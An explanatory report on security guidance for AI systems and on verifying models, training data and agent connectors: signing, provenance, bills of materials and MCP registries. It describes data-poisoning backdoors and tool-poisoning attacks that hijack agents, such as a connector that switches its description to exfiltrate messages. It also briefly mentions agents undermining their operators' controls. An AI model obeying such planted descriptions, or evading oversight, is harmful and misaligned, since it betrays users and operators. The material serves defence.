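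SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which NIST published in July 2024, is a profile of the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for building software securely. It identifies the model artefacts that are critical to security and good practices for protecting them. One practice it adds to the framework is confirming the integrity of training, testing and fine-tuning data before use. In the overlay for AI developers, NIST proposes to map SP 800-53 controls to these artefacts and practices, and to those in AI 800-1, its draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. A developer could then meet many of the AI-specific practices through controls that its organisation already knows how to assess.

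### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles rather than selecting controls from a catalogue. The principles cover the life of an AI system, from design through development, deployment and maintenance to disposal. They include tracking and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data, models and prompts, and disposing of data and models properly. Individual provisions apply to named roles, such as developers and system operators.

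In April 2025, ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code, and kept the 13 principles. It later developed this work into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The document's standing therefore changed more than its content. Buyers in other countries may find it easier to require an ETSI standard in a contract than a British government code.

The code and the standard are easier to adopt than NIST's overlays because an organisation can read them without knowing SP 800-53, but they give engineers less specific guidance. For example, a principle about protecting assets applies to the invoice company's model weights, but the company would still have to decide which accounts may read them. A company that follows both sets of documents would need a crosswalk, a table matching their entries.

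### The state of the drafts in late 2026

NIST is behind schedule. In January 2026, it planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of the US government's 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. On 20 October, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's official page, listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST had hoped to finish the whole series in 2027, if resources allowed.

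The profile is also behind schedule. NIST had planned an initial public draft, the stage after the preliminary draft, for 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". In its roadmap, NIST (2025) also planned a third workshop before the final version and left open whether to issue a second public draft.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
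| IR 8605 | Overview and method of the overlays | Outlined January 2026; no public draft listed by 20 October |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI overlay | Outlined January 2026; no public draft listed by 20 October |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI overlay | Planned |
| IR 8605C | Overlay for AI developers | Planned |
| IR 8605D | Single-agent and multi-agent overlay | Planned |
| IR 8596 | Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025; comments under review in mid-November 2026 |
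| SP 800-218A | Secure development of AI models | Final, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Draft |
| SP 800-239 | Security of AI data centres | Initial public draft; comments closed 25 September 2026 |
| UK code of practice | Baseline security for AI | Published January 2025 |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Baseline security for AI | Published April 2025; European Standard EN 304 223 followed |

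The term "super intelligence" in these titles comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", but need not change documents already issued. NIST confirmed on 20 October that COSAiS had become COSIS for this reason. The project pages use the new term and older publications keep the old one, so finding all the material requires searching under both names. The change affects only the wording, so "Predictive SI" on NIST's page refers to the same class of model as before, including one that forecasts when a machine will need repair.

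The drafts may influence what others expect of a company even before they are finished. Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could treat the voluntary profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives a precedent in SP 800-53 itself, which some government contractors must implement.

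### Whether conventional controls are enough

The consultation on the Cyber AI Profile drew more than 1,400 comments and exposed a disagreement about how much AI changes cybersecurity. The preliminary draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" for outcomes where the drafters found nothing specific to AI. NIST reports that stakeholders consistently wanted the profile to build on existing practice rather than invent a separate discipline. NIST gives the example that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting data in cold storage.

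Some reviewers objected that the phrase hides real differences. They pointed out that attackers can extract weights, manipulate prompts and exploit training data in ways that standard controls don't cover. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards, such as for telemetry (the data a system reports about its own operation), agents' privileges and tests of incident recovery.

Both sides can be right about weights, because they are describing different attacks. Encrypting the stored file protects against a thief who copies the disk, but not against someone who queries the running model, because the model uses the decrypted weights to answer.

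NIST's preferred new wording is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is more precise, but its definition would still say that the existing programme's activities are sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk. The drafters' failure to find a difference doesn't fully support that claim, especially for new kinds of agent. NIST also considered using the definition to remind organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, integrations and the channels through which a system acts. That reminder would be more useful to the invoice company, with its payment connector.

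The disagreement is sharper for agents. Least privilege depends on someone being able to say in advance what a task requires, but an agent can change its plan halfway through a request. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST expects access rights to change over a model's life, which is a much slower process. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a request for information on securing agents in January 2026, and NIST included agentic AI in the profile's working session on 5 May. NIST is addressing agent identity separately.

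MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST IR 8621, a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report concludes that incident response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Some participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react. A technically secure agent can also do harm through its own unintended actions, in which case there may be no intruder to expel. NIST therefore plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response, with a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

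The federal guidance issued so far departs less from existing practice. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists the five phases as preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, and notes that the practices draw on the existing SP 800-61. A security team would recognise that sequence but be less familiar with the work within it, such as confirming that an agent is contained before allowing it to resume.

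Part of the dispute arises because the catalogue's controls are general. Almost everyone agrees that least privilege applies to agents, so the claim that existing controls cover AI is easy to defend at that level but proves little. The invoice agent could comply with least privilege and still pay a fraudster, because its job is to make payments and it needs the connector to do so. SP 800-53 also includes an enhancement for dual authorisation, AC-03(02), which requires two people to approve a specified action. Requiring this for any change to a supplier's bank details could stop the fraud even if the hidden text had completely misled the model.

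The catalogue contains more of what the company needs than critics of conventional controls might expect, but the company has to know that dual authorisation belongs on that particular step. An overlay is meant to supply this knowledge. NIST planned to release the agent volume last, so companies already deploying agents have to select the controls themselves.

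## Verifying the origin and integrity of models and training data

Access rules and a change procedure protect the invoice agent's weights only after the company receives them. The company needs a signature, provenance record or bill of materials that comes with the model to find out who made the file and whether anyone altered it before it arrived.

### Training as a build

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper in the SAIF series, describes tampering and keeping track of dependencies as the two main concerns in the software supply chain. In the SolarWinds hack of 2020, intruders tampered with the update process of a network product, inserting malicious code that opened backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. The Log4Shell flaw affected millions of applications and devices through Log4j, a Java package that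 could sit twelve layers deep in a program's dependencies.

Both concerns carry over to AI, with different things in the same places:

| Ordinary software | AI |
|---|---|
| Source code and outside packages | Training code, training framework, datasets, any pretrained model |
| Build | Training, or the processing of a dataset |
| Finished package | Trained model, or the processed dataset |
| Package repository | Model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models |

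Datasets become dependencies of the models trained on them. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned or unlicensed records, its users have to find every model they trained on it, much as they once had to find every program that contained Log4j.

The comparison with software is weaker for development practices. Programmers keep code under version control, review each other's changes and run builds from a script. AI developers often clean, copy and extend datasets without assigning a new version number, and the datasets are too large for people to review after every change. Training often consists of improvised steps across several systems, and engineers sometimes add new data or code to a run that has already started because starting again would cost too much. Developers who find poisoned data may also have to pay to train the model again, whereas fixing a bug and rebuilding software is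 cheap.

Nobody can check a model by reading its weights, so Chaudhuri and colleagues rely on records of how it was made. They treat every later change as a new build that needs its own record. These changes include fine-tuning, which the invoice company has done, and quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory.

### Model files that run code

An attacker can put malicious code in a model file saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and the code runs when someone loads the file. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that in 2023 and early 2024, some people who downloaded freely shared models received programs that could steal data or install backdoors. Google recommends replacing pickle with SafeTensors, a format for storing model weights.

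Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats of five widely used frameworks:

- PyTorch uses pickle, but its `weights_only=True` setting restricts loading to arrays of numbers and simple data types. With the setting off, a file can run any code.
- TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores data rather than Python objects, yet the computation it describes can still run arbitrary code by design.
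- Keras describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain data format. Its "safe mode" blocks a type of layer that can contain Python code.
- ONNX, an exchange format that scikit-learn users can export to, permits only a limited set of predefined operations.
- XGBoost's standard files contain no executable code, though its developers recommend pickle for saving the complete training settings.

A file that contains only weights is safer to load, but the user also needs the code that defines the model. If the user copies that code from a stranger's repository, it can still be malicious.

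Digregorio and colleagues then examined mechanisms advertised as secure that still save a whole model. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that each let an attacker run arbitrary code, including the first officially recognised ones in Keras's safe mode. Their survey suggests that names like "safe mode" lead practitioners to trust these settings more than they should. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and flags suspicious modules in pickle files, which catches some attacks. The invoice company should still choose a weights-only format, keep its loading software up to date and open a new model for the first time on a machine with no access to the company's bank.

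### Signing step by step

An attacker who changes only the numbers in a perfectly safe file format leaves no code for a scanner to find. Signing makes such changes detectable. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which the coalition's governing board approved in September and OASIS Open announced on 18 November 2025, describes the process. It has five main steps:

1. Hash each file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. For extremely large files, the producer can hash portions in parallel.
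2. List the hashes in a manifest. The manifest covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and other files. The producer puts it into a standard form, so that the same files always yield the same manifest.
3. Sign the manifest. The producer does this with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result.
4. Bind the signature to an identity. A certificate can connect the public key to a person, an organisation or an automated training job.
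5. Verify before loading. The consumer decides whether to trust that identity, checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The producer lists the name and hash of each model file in a manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key. The consumer accepts the model only if the signature is valid for the manifest and the hash of every model file on their own disk matches the one listed.

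A single manifest prevents an attacker from combining new weights with an outdated configuration, a mix that would pass if each file had its own signature. The signature is stored next to the model instead of inside it, so the method doesn't depend on the file format.

Step 4 used to be awkward. Hugging Face lets developers sign with GPG keys, an older system in which each developer manages a long-lasting private key. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few did, probably because managing keys takes effort and signing slowed the upload. Anyone who steals a key can also sign malicious files in the owner's name.

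Sigstore, a free signing service, removes most of this work. As *Sentry* (2025) describes it, signers prove who they are through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, and a public log records their identities and signatures. The signer receives a certificate that soon expires, so there is no long-lasting key to steal. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can still verify a model after the certificate expires because the log proves when the model was signed.

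OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a specification, with accompanying software, that applies these techniques to models. Maruseac (2025), who chairs the project, credits contributors from Google, HiddenLayer, Nvidia, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. OMS works with any model format and, according to OpenSSF, accepts self-signed certificates and ordinary key pairs as well as Sigstore. CoSAI recommends OMS over general signing formats, some of which handle very large files poorly. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for the October 2025 release, labels the software alpha.

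### Where verification goes wrong

CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model, but this is true only if the consumer checks the signature and knows whose signature to expect. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a demonstration in which somebody edited a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a path that looked legitimate. That person could also have signed the edited model with a valid signature. The invoice company therefore has to find out which identity the developer signs with from somewhere other than the download page, and record it before downloading anything.

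A signature may also cover too little of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and other auxiliary files distributed with a model. Publishers commonly sign only the weights or the packaged program and treat templates as text that anyone may edit. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

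CoSAI wants producers to sign a model as soon as training finishes, since an insider could alter it before publication, and perhaps to sign it again when they publish. Consumers should verify the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it.

Many serving systems don't verify the models they load. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. An operator can have Kubernetes check the signature on a program's container image (the packaged program) before the program starts. But KServe usually downloads the model only after that check, from an address whose contents can change, and doesn't verify it. Kliukovkin proposes that operators specify the expected hash in advance and that the downloading component reject any model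 with a different hash.

Slower delivery is a poor reason to skip checking a model's hash. In Kliukovkin's benchmark, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The proposal was still under review when he published in July 2026, and it would not prevent another program with access to the same storage from changing the files after the check.

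### Provenance and the SLSA levels

CoSAI uses the term "integrity claim" for a statement that a file has a particular hash. A provenance claim also identifies the process and inputs that produced the file, and a property claim describes a property of the model, such as its score on a test. A named identity signs each claim.

The main scheme for provenance is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Google derived it from an internal system that stops any single employee from putting unreviewed code into production, and later donated it to OpenSSF. Its levels rate how hard it would be to falsify the record. SLSA's *Build* defines four:

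| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A provenance record, possibly unsigned or incomplete | Mistakes |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from them | Tampering during the build |

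Suppose an engineer at the invoice company fine-tunes the model on a workstation, using a script that automatically records its inputs. This setup could reach L1, but the engineer could edit the record afterwards. A hosted training service that generates and signs the record itself could reach L2. For L3, the service would also have to prevent other customers' jobs from affecting the run and prevent the engineer's training code from accessing the signing key.

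The current version of SLSA is 1.2. Version 1.0 reduced the original specification's single sequence of levels to a build track, and version 1.2 restored source code as a separate track. A working draft adds tracks for dependencies and the build environment, according to SLSA's *What's new*. The dependencies track would be particularly useful for models, because so much of a model comes from third parties.

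Google was adopting SLSA for its own models in 2024 and found the higher levels hard to reach. Training takes a long time, needs special hardware and is difficult to isolate. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare three ways to collect the record:

- The software that loads data and saves models can log what it handles, but engineers have many other ways to read a file.
- Infrastructure logs capture every file access, but it is often hard to tell which dataset or model a low-level entry refers to.
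- A sandbox can block any input that the job didn't declare. This gives the best record, but only if the whole organisation runs its training that way.

CoSAI defines three maturity levels by how much a signature covers. At the first level, a producer signs the finished model. At the second, signatures link the model to the models and other inputs it came from. At the third, signed records also describe the training process and the model's properties in a structured form, so that software can enforce a rule such as "reject any model trained on an unapproved dataset". CoSAI expects partners at different levels to work together for some time, so a company may receive a detailed record for one model and only a signature for another.

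### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and related documentation. Two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have been adding fields for AI. A bill of materials differs from a model card, the descriptive page that developers publish with a model, mainly in being machine-readable. If a dataset is withdrawn over stolen records, a company can search its bills of materials for that dataset in minutes, whereas someone would have to read through the model cards to find it.

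In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google were unconvinced that AI needed a separate kind of bill of materials. They argued that SLSA provenance could hold the supply chain information and that model cards usually contained the rest, though they allowed that their view might change. *TAIBOM* (2025) criticises the CycloneDX and SPDX extensions because their trust guarantees are limited and often unverifiable. A publisher can leave out an embarrassing dataset, and nothing in the format reveals the omission. Signing the bill would prevent others from changing it undetected, but it wouldn't ensure that the publisher's list was complete.

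### The three records for the invoice agent

The company has two models to account for, the one it downloaded and the one it made by fine-tuning.

| Record | For the downloaded model | For the fine-tuned model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The named developer signed exactly these files | The company signed exactly these files | How the model was trained and how it behaves |
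| Provenance record | The process and inputs behind the weights, as far as the developer recorded them | The original weights, invoice dataset and training job | Whether the inputs were sound |
| Bill of materials | The datasets, software and licences that the developer lists | The same, plus the company's own dataset and software | Whether the list is complete and true |

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches the new file. The company should therefore verify the original, fine-tune it, sign the result and include the original's hash in the new provenance record. An auditor could then follow the chain from the running agent back to the developer. If a thief later swapped the weights on the server, the company's signature would no longer verify. However, the signatures and provenance record could all still be valid even if a dishonest supplier had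 planted invoices in the fine-tuning data.

### The signed file and the file that runs

Many users run a quantised version of a model, which a third party often makes from the developer's release. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied quantised models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. They write the quantised file as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*).

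*T* is the quantisation process and *W* the full-precision weights. *θ* is the recipe that sets how precisely to store each part, *C* is calibration data, *M* covers the tokenizer and other non-weight parts, and *E* is the computing environment. The developer's signature on the weights covers only *W*. The third party could sign the quantised file *Q*, but this would prove only who made it, since a dishonest quantiser can also sign a backdoored file.

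One remedy under study comes from ordinary software, where an independent party rebuilds a program and checks that the result is identical. More than 96% of packages in one release of Debian, a Linux system, pass this test. Among the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained model weights, and none recorded the full environment needed to repeat the quantisation, which the format has no field for. For 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data were available in principle, so the missing environment record was the only obstacle to repeating it.

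Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories by one publisher. The information on the model cards was enough to reproduce only one. After they added the recipe and one compiler setting, seven matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. The setting controls whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds, which can change the stored weights. Standardising it had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested. They could not regenerate the calibration data exactly, so a publisher would have to supply the original file with its hash.

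They also tested whether a statistical comparison could replace an exact match. It caught randomly scattered changes once these affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but missed a small targeted edit. The case for exact rebuilding is therefore strong, although the trial was small and mostly used one publisher's files. If the developer's own weights are malicious, a quantisation made without tampering will still reproduce the malicious model.

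### Lineage, cleaning and access for training data

Records for training data need to start earlier than records for a model, because people change the data so often before training, by removing duplicates, filling in missing fields, adding labels and merging sources. Lineage is the record of these changes and of the resulting models. Provenance, as Google uses the term, also covers the infrastructure and cryptographic signatures.

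Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend treating each transformed dataset as a new one, with its own provenance record that points back to the original. Google gives every version of a dataset and a model a unique identifier and records its owner, location, format and hash, among other details. Versions must be immutable, so a correction creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. If the invoice company discovered in November that a supplier had been fraudulent since spring, it could use these records to quickly find which dataset versions contain that supplier's invoices and which models it trained on those versions.

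Google left open how much detail a training data record should keep. A record that names only the dataset is small. A record with a cryptographic commitment to every example could show whether a particular example, such as an invoice, was used in training, but it would be larger and take more work to produce. Constantly changing data, such as a live search log, is even harder to record, and Google suggests it may need a more specialised approach than stable, versioned datasets.

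Sanitisation means removing or correcting harmful, faulty or unsuitable records. Google recommends sanitising outside data early. Cleaning can itself introduce errors, because a human labeller may deliberately mislabel records and an automated one may have a bug. Access control limits who can clean the data. At the invoice company, the person who adds invoices to the training set shouldn't also approve a new version for use.

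In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published similar guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, in which incoming data gradually comes to differ from the training data. The agencies recommend using reliable sources, tracking provenance, checking integrity with hashes, classifying data to decide who may access it, encrypting it and deleting it securely. They also recommend digital signatures for trusted revisions of a dataset, a question that Google had left open a year earlier. Maruseac lists dataset signatures among the next goals of the OpenSSF project.

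### How little poisoned data may be enough

Sharif's draft specification for signing every stage from training data to a model's output refers to research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The figure comes from an experiment that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), using more text for the larger ones, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

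The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but was unreliable with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In this experiment, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

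Gibberish is easy to measure and fairly harmless, and the experiment left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or subtler behaviour. The invoice company shouldn't treat 250 as a safety threshold for its own data. The experiment does suggest that a large, mostly clean dataset offers less protection than one would expect, and that spot checks will usually miss the few bad records.

Sharif uses the figure to argue for a signed chain from data to output. Such a chain would detect a document inserted after the dataset was signed, but not one that was already on a web page when the developer collected the data.

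### Valid signatures on bad models

If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned text and signs it, the signature will verify and an L3 provenance record will correctly name the dataset. A signed test score may also be accurate, because a backdoor triggered only by a rare phrase needn't affect an ordinary test. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells producers to combine it with testing and validation.

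CoSAI's approach relies on accountability instead. Producers sign their claims, and consumers decide whom to believe and stop trusting producers caught making false claims. This works reasonably well among companies with reputations to protect, but less well against someone who creates an identity for a single attack. In either case, the consumer learns of the problem only after relying on the claim.

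The records are more useful once something has gone wrong. If a developer announces that one version of a model was trained on poisoned data, the invoice company can compare hashes to see whether it has that version and use its own provenance records to find every fine-tuned copy. Without the hashes and records, it would have to guess from file names and dates.

CoSAI goes too far in suggesting that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability. A signature can help a developer show that a harmful file was not theirs, but if the file was theirs, it helps a claimant prove that.

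### Use on public model hubs

Nvidia is the clearest example of adoption. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but this covers only one publisher's own models. There seems to be no comparable count of signed models for Hugging Face, where most sharing happens. On the consumer side, Kliukovkin found that checking signatures when serving a model was still manual in mid-2026.

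*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits, the changes that programmers save to a code repository. The comparison with models is rough, but signing tools for code are much older than those for models, so low adoption on model hubs would hardly be surprising.

More evidence exists on bills of materials, but it concerns the information available to fill them. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from the 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face. They used an OWASP tool to generate a bill for each model from its repository and score the result out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

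Every bill had the basic fields, such as the format version and a serial number, partly because the tool creates them itself. On average, the bills covered only 19.5% of the model-card category, which includes datasets, limitations and safety risks. About 39% named a dataset and 73% a licence. Only 211 of the 97,940 bills had a description that the researchers counted as meaningful. The score measures whether a field is filled in, so a false entry counts as much as a true one.

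An earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found training datasets disclosed for only 14% and licences for 32%. The higher figures from Erfan and colleagues may reflect their focus on models that people download, so they don't show that disclosure has improved.

The invoice company may well find that the model it wants has no signature and only a partial description of its training data. It can still download the files from the developer's official page, record their hashes and refuse to load files that don't match. This detects any later change to the files, but not changes made before the hashes were recorded.

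## Securing the tools, connectors and skills that agents load

The invoice company can hash its model files once and refuse to load any file that no longer matches its hash. The agent's email connector is harder to protect this way, because it supplies some content only while the agent is running, and that content can change from day to day.

### How a running agent acquires parts

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to link agents to outside tools and data. Developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the protocol's July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, a connector is a "server", and the part of the agent application that talks to it is the "client". A company can install a connector as a package on its own machine or use one that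 runs on the supplier's computers.

An agent typically acquires and uses a connector as follows:

1. Somebody adds the connector to the agent's configuration, or the application finds it in a registry, which is a catalogue of available connectors.
2. The client asks the connector for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the inputs that the tool accepts.
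3. The application gives these entries to the model, which uses them to decide which tool to call and what data to send.
4. The connector does the work and returns a result, which the model also reads.
5. Later, the supplier adds a tool, rewrites a description or changes the code.

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a task. The invoice company might install one that explains how to reconcile a supplier's monthly statement. The agent usually sees only a short summary of the skill until a task seems to match it, then reads the full instructions and may run any scripts that come with them.

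The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that an approved connector can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval, and that users are often unaware of the change.

The protocol's July release delivers changes to tools faster but adds no check on them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients can subscribe to notices that a tool list has changed, and each list now has a stated lifetime, after which the client should fetch it again. None of the changes it describes requires tool definitions to be signed, or a person to approve them when they change. A client could therefore follow the new rules and still pass a rewritten tool description to the model without any check.

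### Descriptions as a supply chain input

An agent's model reads the description of a tool every time it chooses one, so a supplier can alter the agent's behavior by editing a sentence in that description, without changing the code. The documentation of an ordinary software package influences the programmer who reads it but not the running program.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which the coalition's governing board approved on 8 January, calls malicious changes to this text "tool poisoning". It has a separate entry for attacks on the schema, such as hidden parameters or malicious default values. Conventional software can check that a schema is well formed, but somebody still has to judge whether an email tool needs an extra field for "background information".

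The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp connector and a malicious one. The malicious connector had a harmless description when the user installed it, but after its second use it switched to one that induced the agent to expose the user's messages through the genuine connector. A reviewer could have read every line of the WhatsApp connector without finding the problem, and would also have found nothing by reviewing the malicious connector on the day it was installed.

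Code scanners look for known vulnerabilities, suspicious function calls and signs of concealment. A malicious tool description in plain English may contain none of these. The reviewer has to know what the tool is for, because "Send a copy of each message to the archive address" is a normal instruction in a backup tool but theft in a tool that has no reason to keep an archive. Skills are even harder to check, because prompt injection filters look for instructions where there should be only data, and a skill is supposed to consist of instructions.

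Clients should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to a passage of the MCP specification quoted by CoSAI. Clients still need a way to decide which servers to trust.

### Approved registries

The MCP project opened an official registry in preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By November, the registry had close to two thousand entries, according to *One Year of MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

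A listing in the official registry is not an endorsement of the connector. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, which still labels the service a preview, explains that the registry holds only metadata, such as a connector's name, location and launch instructions. The code stays in package registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). The project leaves security scanning to those package registries and to the marketplaces that build on the official registry's data. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware when they find it but won't remove a connector for having security vulnerabilities.

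CoSAI therefore recommends that each organisation keep its own list of approved connectors, with a documented security review for each, and install them from a private repository. The official registry doesn't accept private connectors, but its maintainers publish its interface, so a company can build an internal registry that agent applications query in the same way.

Employees can bypass an approved list by pasting an unlisted connector's address into a desktop agent. CoSAI counts such "shadow" servers among the threats specific to MCP, and both CoSAI and the NSA recommend scanning for them.

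### Publisher verification

The official registry links each connector's name to an account or domain the publisher has shown it controls. Under the Model Context Protocol publishing guide, a developer who signs in through GitHub can publish only under that GitHub name, and a company that proves control of example.com can publish under `com.example`. The registry also looks for a matching name inside a container image, according to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, so a publisher cannot simply claim somebody else's image.

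These checks stop a stranger from using an email provider's domain, but a stranger can still register a similar domain and pass the same test. They also don't show that the publisher is honest or still controls the account. The invoice company would have to get the right name from the provider itself, as it would for the identity behind a model's signature.

Verification also fails if the agent ignores the full name. The NSA reports that some systems automatically look up tools by short name, in public registries or among local programs, which has allowed attackers to substitute a tool with the same name. For shared online services, CoSAI advises choosing the connector that the service's provider hosts, such as GitHub's connector for GitHub.

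### Pinned versions

Pinning means fixing the exact version an organisation will install. CoSAI recommends identifying the version by its hash and avoiding version ranges. A range such as "any release of version 1" would allow a malicious release as soon as it appeared, whereas a hash matches only the reviewed files. The pin has to cover the connector's dependencies too.

The registry's records help only partly. Nobody can change a version's metadata after publication, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, but the metadata only points to a package or an address. It may identify a container image by a readable tag such as `1.0.0`, which the publisher can move to a different image. Using the image's digest, a hash of its contents, avoids this problem, and the registry accepts digests too.

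Pinning doesn't work for a connector that runs on its supplier's computers, because the company has no copy to hash. CoSAI suggests remote attestation, in which special hardware produces signed evidence of which code is running, but the supplier has to offer it. If the supplier doesn't, the company can monitor the tool list and the connector's results but has to trust the supplier about the code.

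### Review of descriptions as well as code

A reviewer should read everything that the model will read, including parameter names, default values and schema text. The reviewer should read the raw text, because a normal display might not show instructions hidden with unusual Unicode characters, which CoSAI lists among its examples. The reviewer also has to consider the agent's other connectors. For example, a sentence about payments in an email tool's description would be a reason to reject the tool even if its code were perfect.

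A skill's review covers its instructions, its scripts and any web address from which it fetches more material. The review does not cover what the agent fetches later, so the safest course is to refuse skills that load further instructions from the internet or to store a reviewed copy of those instructions locally.

A language model can help review hundreds of connectors by comparing each tool's description with its stated purpose. But a description may also be written to mislead the reviewing model, so the model's approval alone is weak evidence.

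### Re-approval after changes

A company can detect changes to tool definitions with the method that signing uses for model files. Let *L* be the tool list at the time of approval, *C* a procedure that puts it into a standard form and *H* a hash function. The company stores

*h* = *H*(*C*(*L*))

with its record of the approval. Whenever the client fetches a new list *L′*, it calculates *H*(*C*(*L′*)) and compares the result with *h*. If the two differ, it withholds the changed tools from the model and shows a reviewer the old and new text.

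Two changes in the July specification make this easier. Tool lists no longer vary between connections, and connectors should return their tools in a consistent order. The project made these changes for scaling and caching, but they also reduce false alarms. A third change puts the name of the requested tool in the header of each web request, which lets a gateway between agent and connector block unapproved tools without reading the whole message. The gateway would still allow a tool with an approved name and a rewritten description.

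The hash reveals any change to the wording of a tool's definition but not to the code behind it, so a company needs to pin packages as well as compare definitions. Minor edits would also trigger the comparison, and if each one produced a pop-up, users would soon approve them without reading. CoSAI lists this "approval fatigue" as a threat in its own right. It would be better to send changes to one person who knows the connector than to whoever is using the agent. CoSAI also wants organisations to re-certify approved connectors regularly, which gives them a chance to notice when an unchanged connector has gained access to more sensitive data.

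### Removal

When the official registry's maintainers remove a connector, they mark it "deleted" but usually leave its metadata available. Marketplaces, which the project expects to refresh their lists about once an hour, may then drop it too, but neither step uninstalls it from users' computers.

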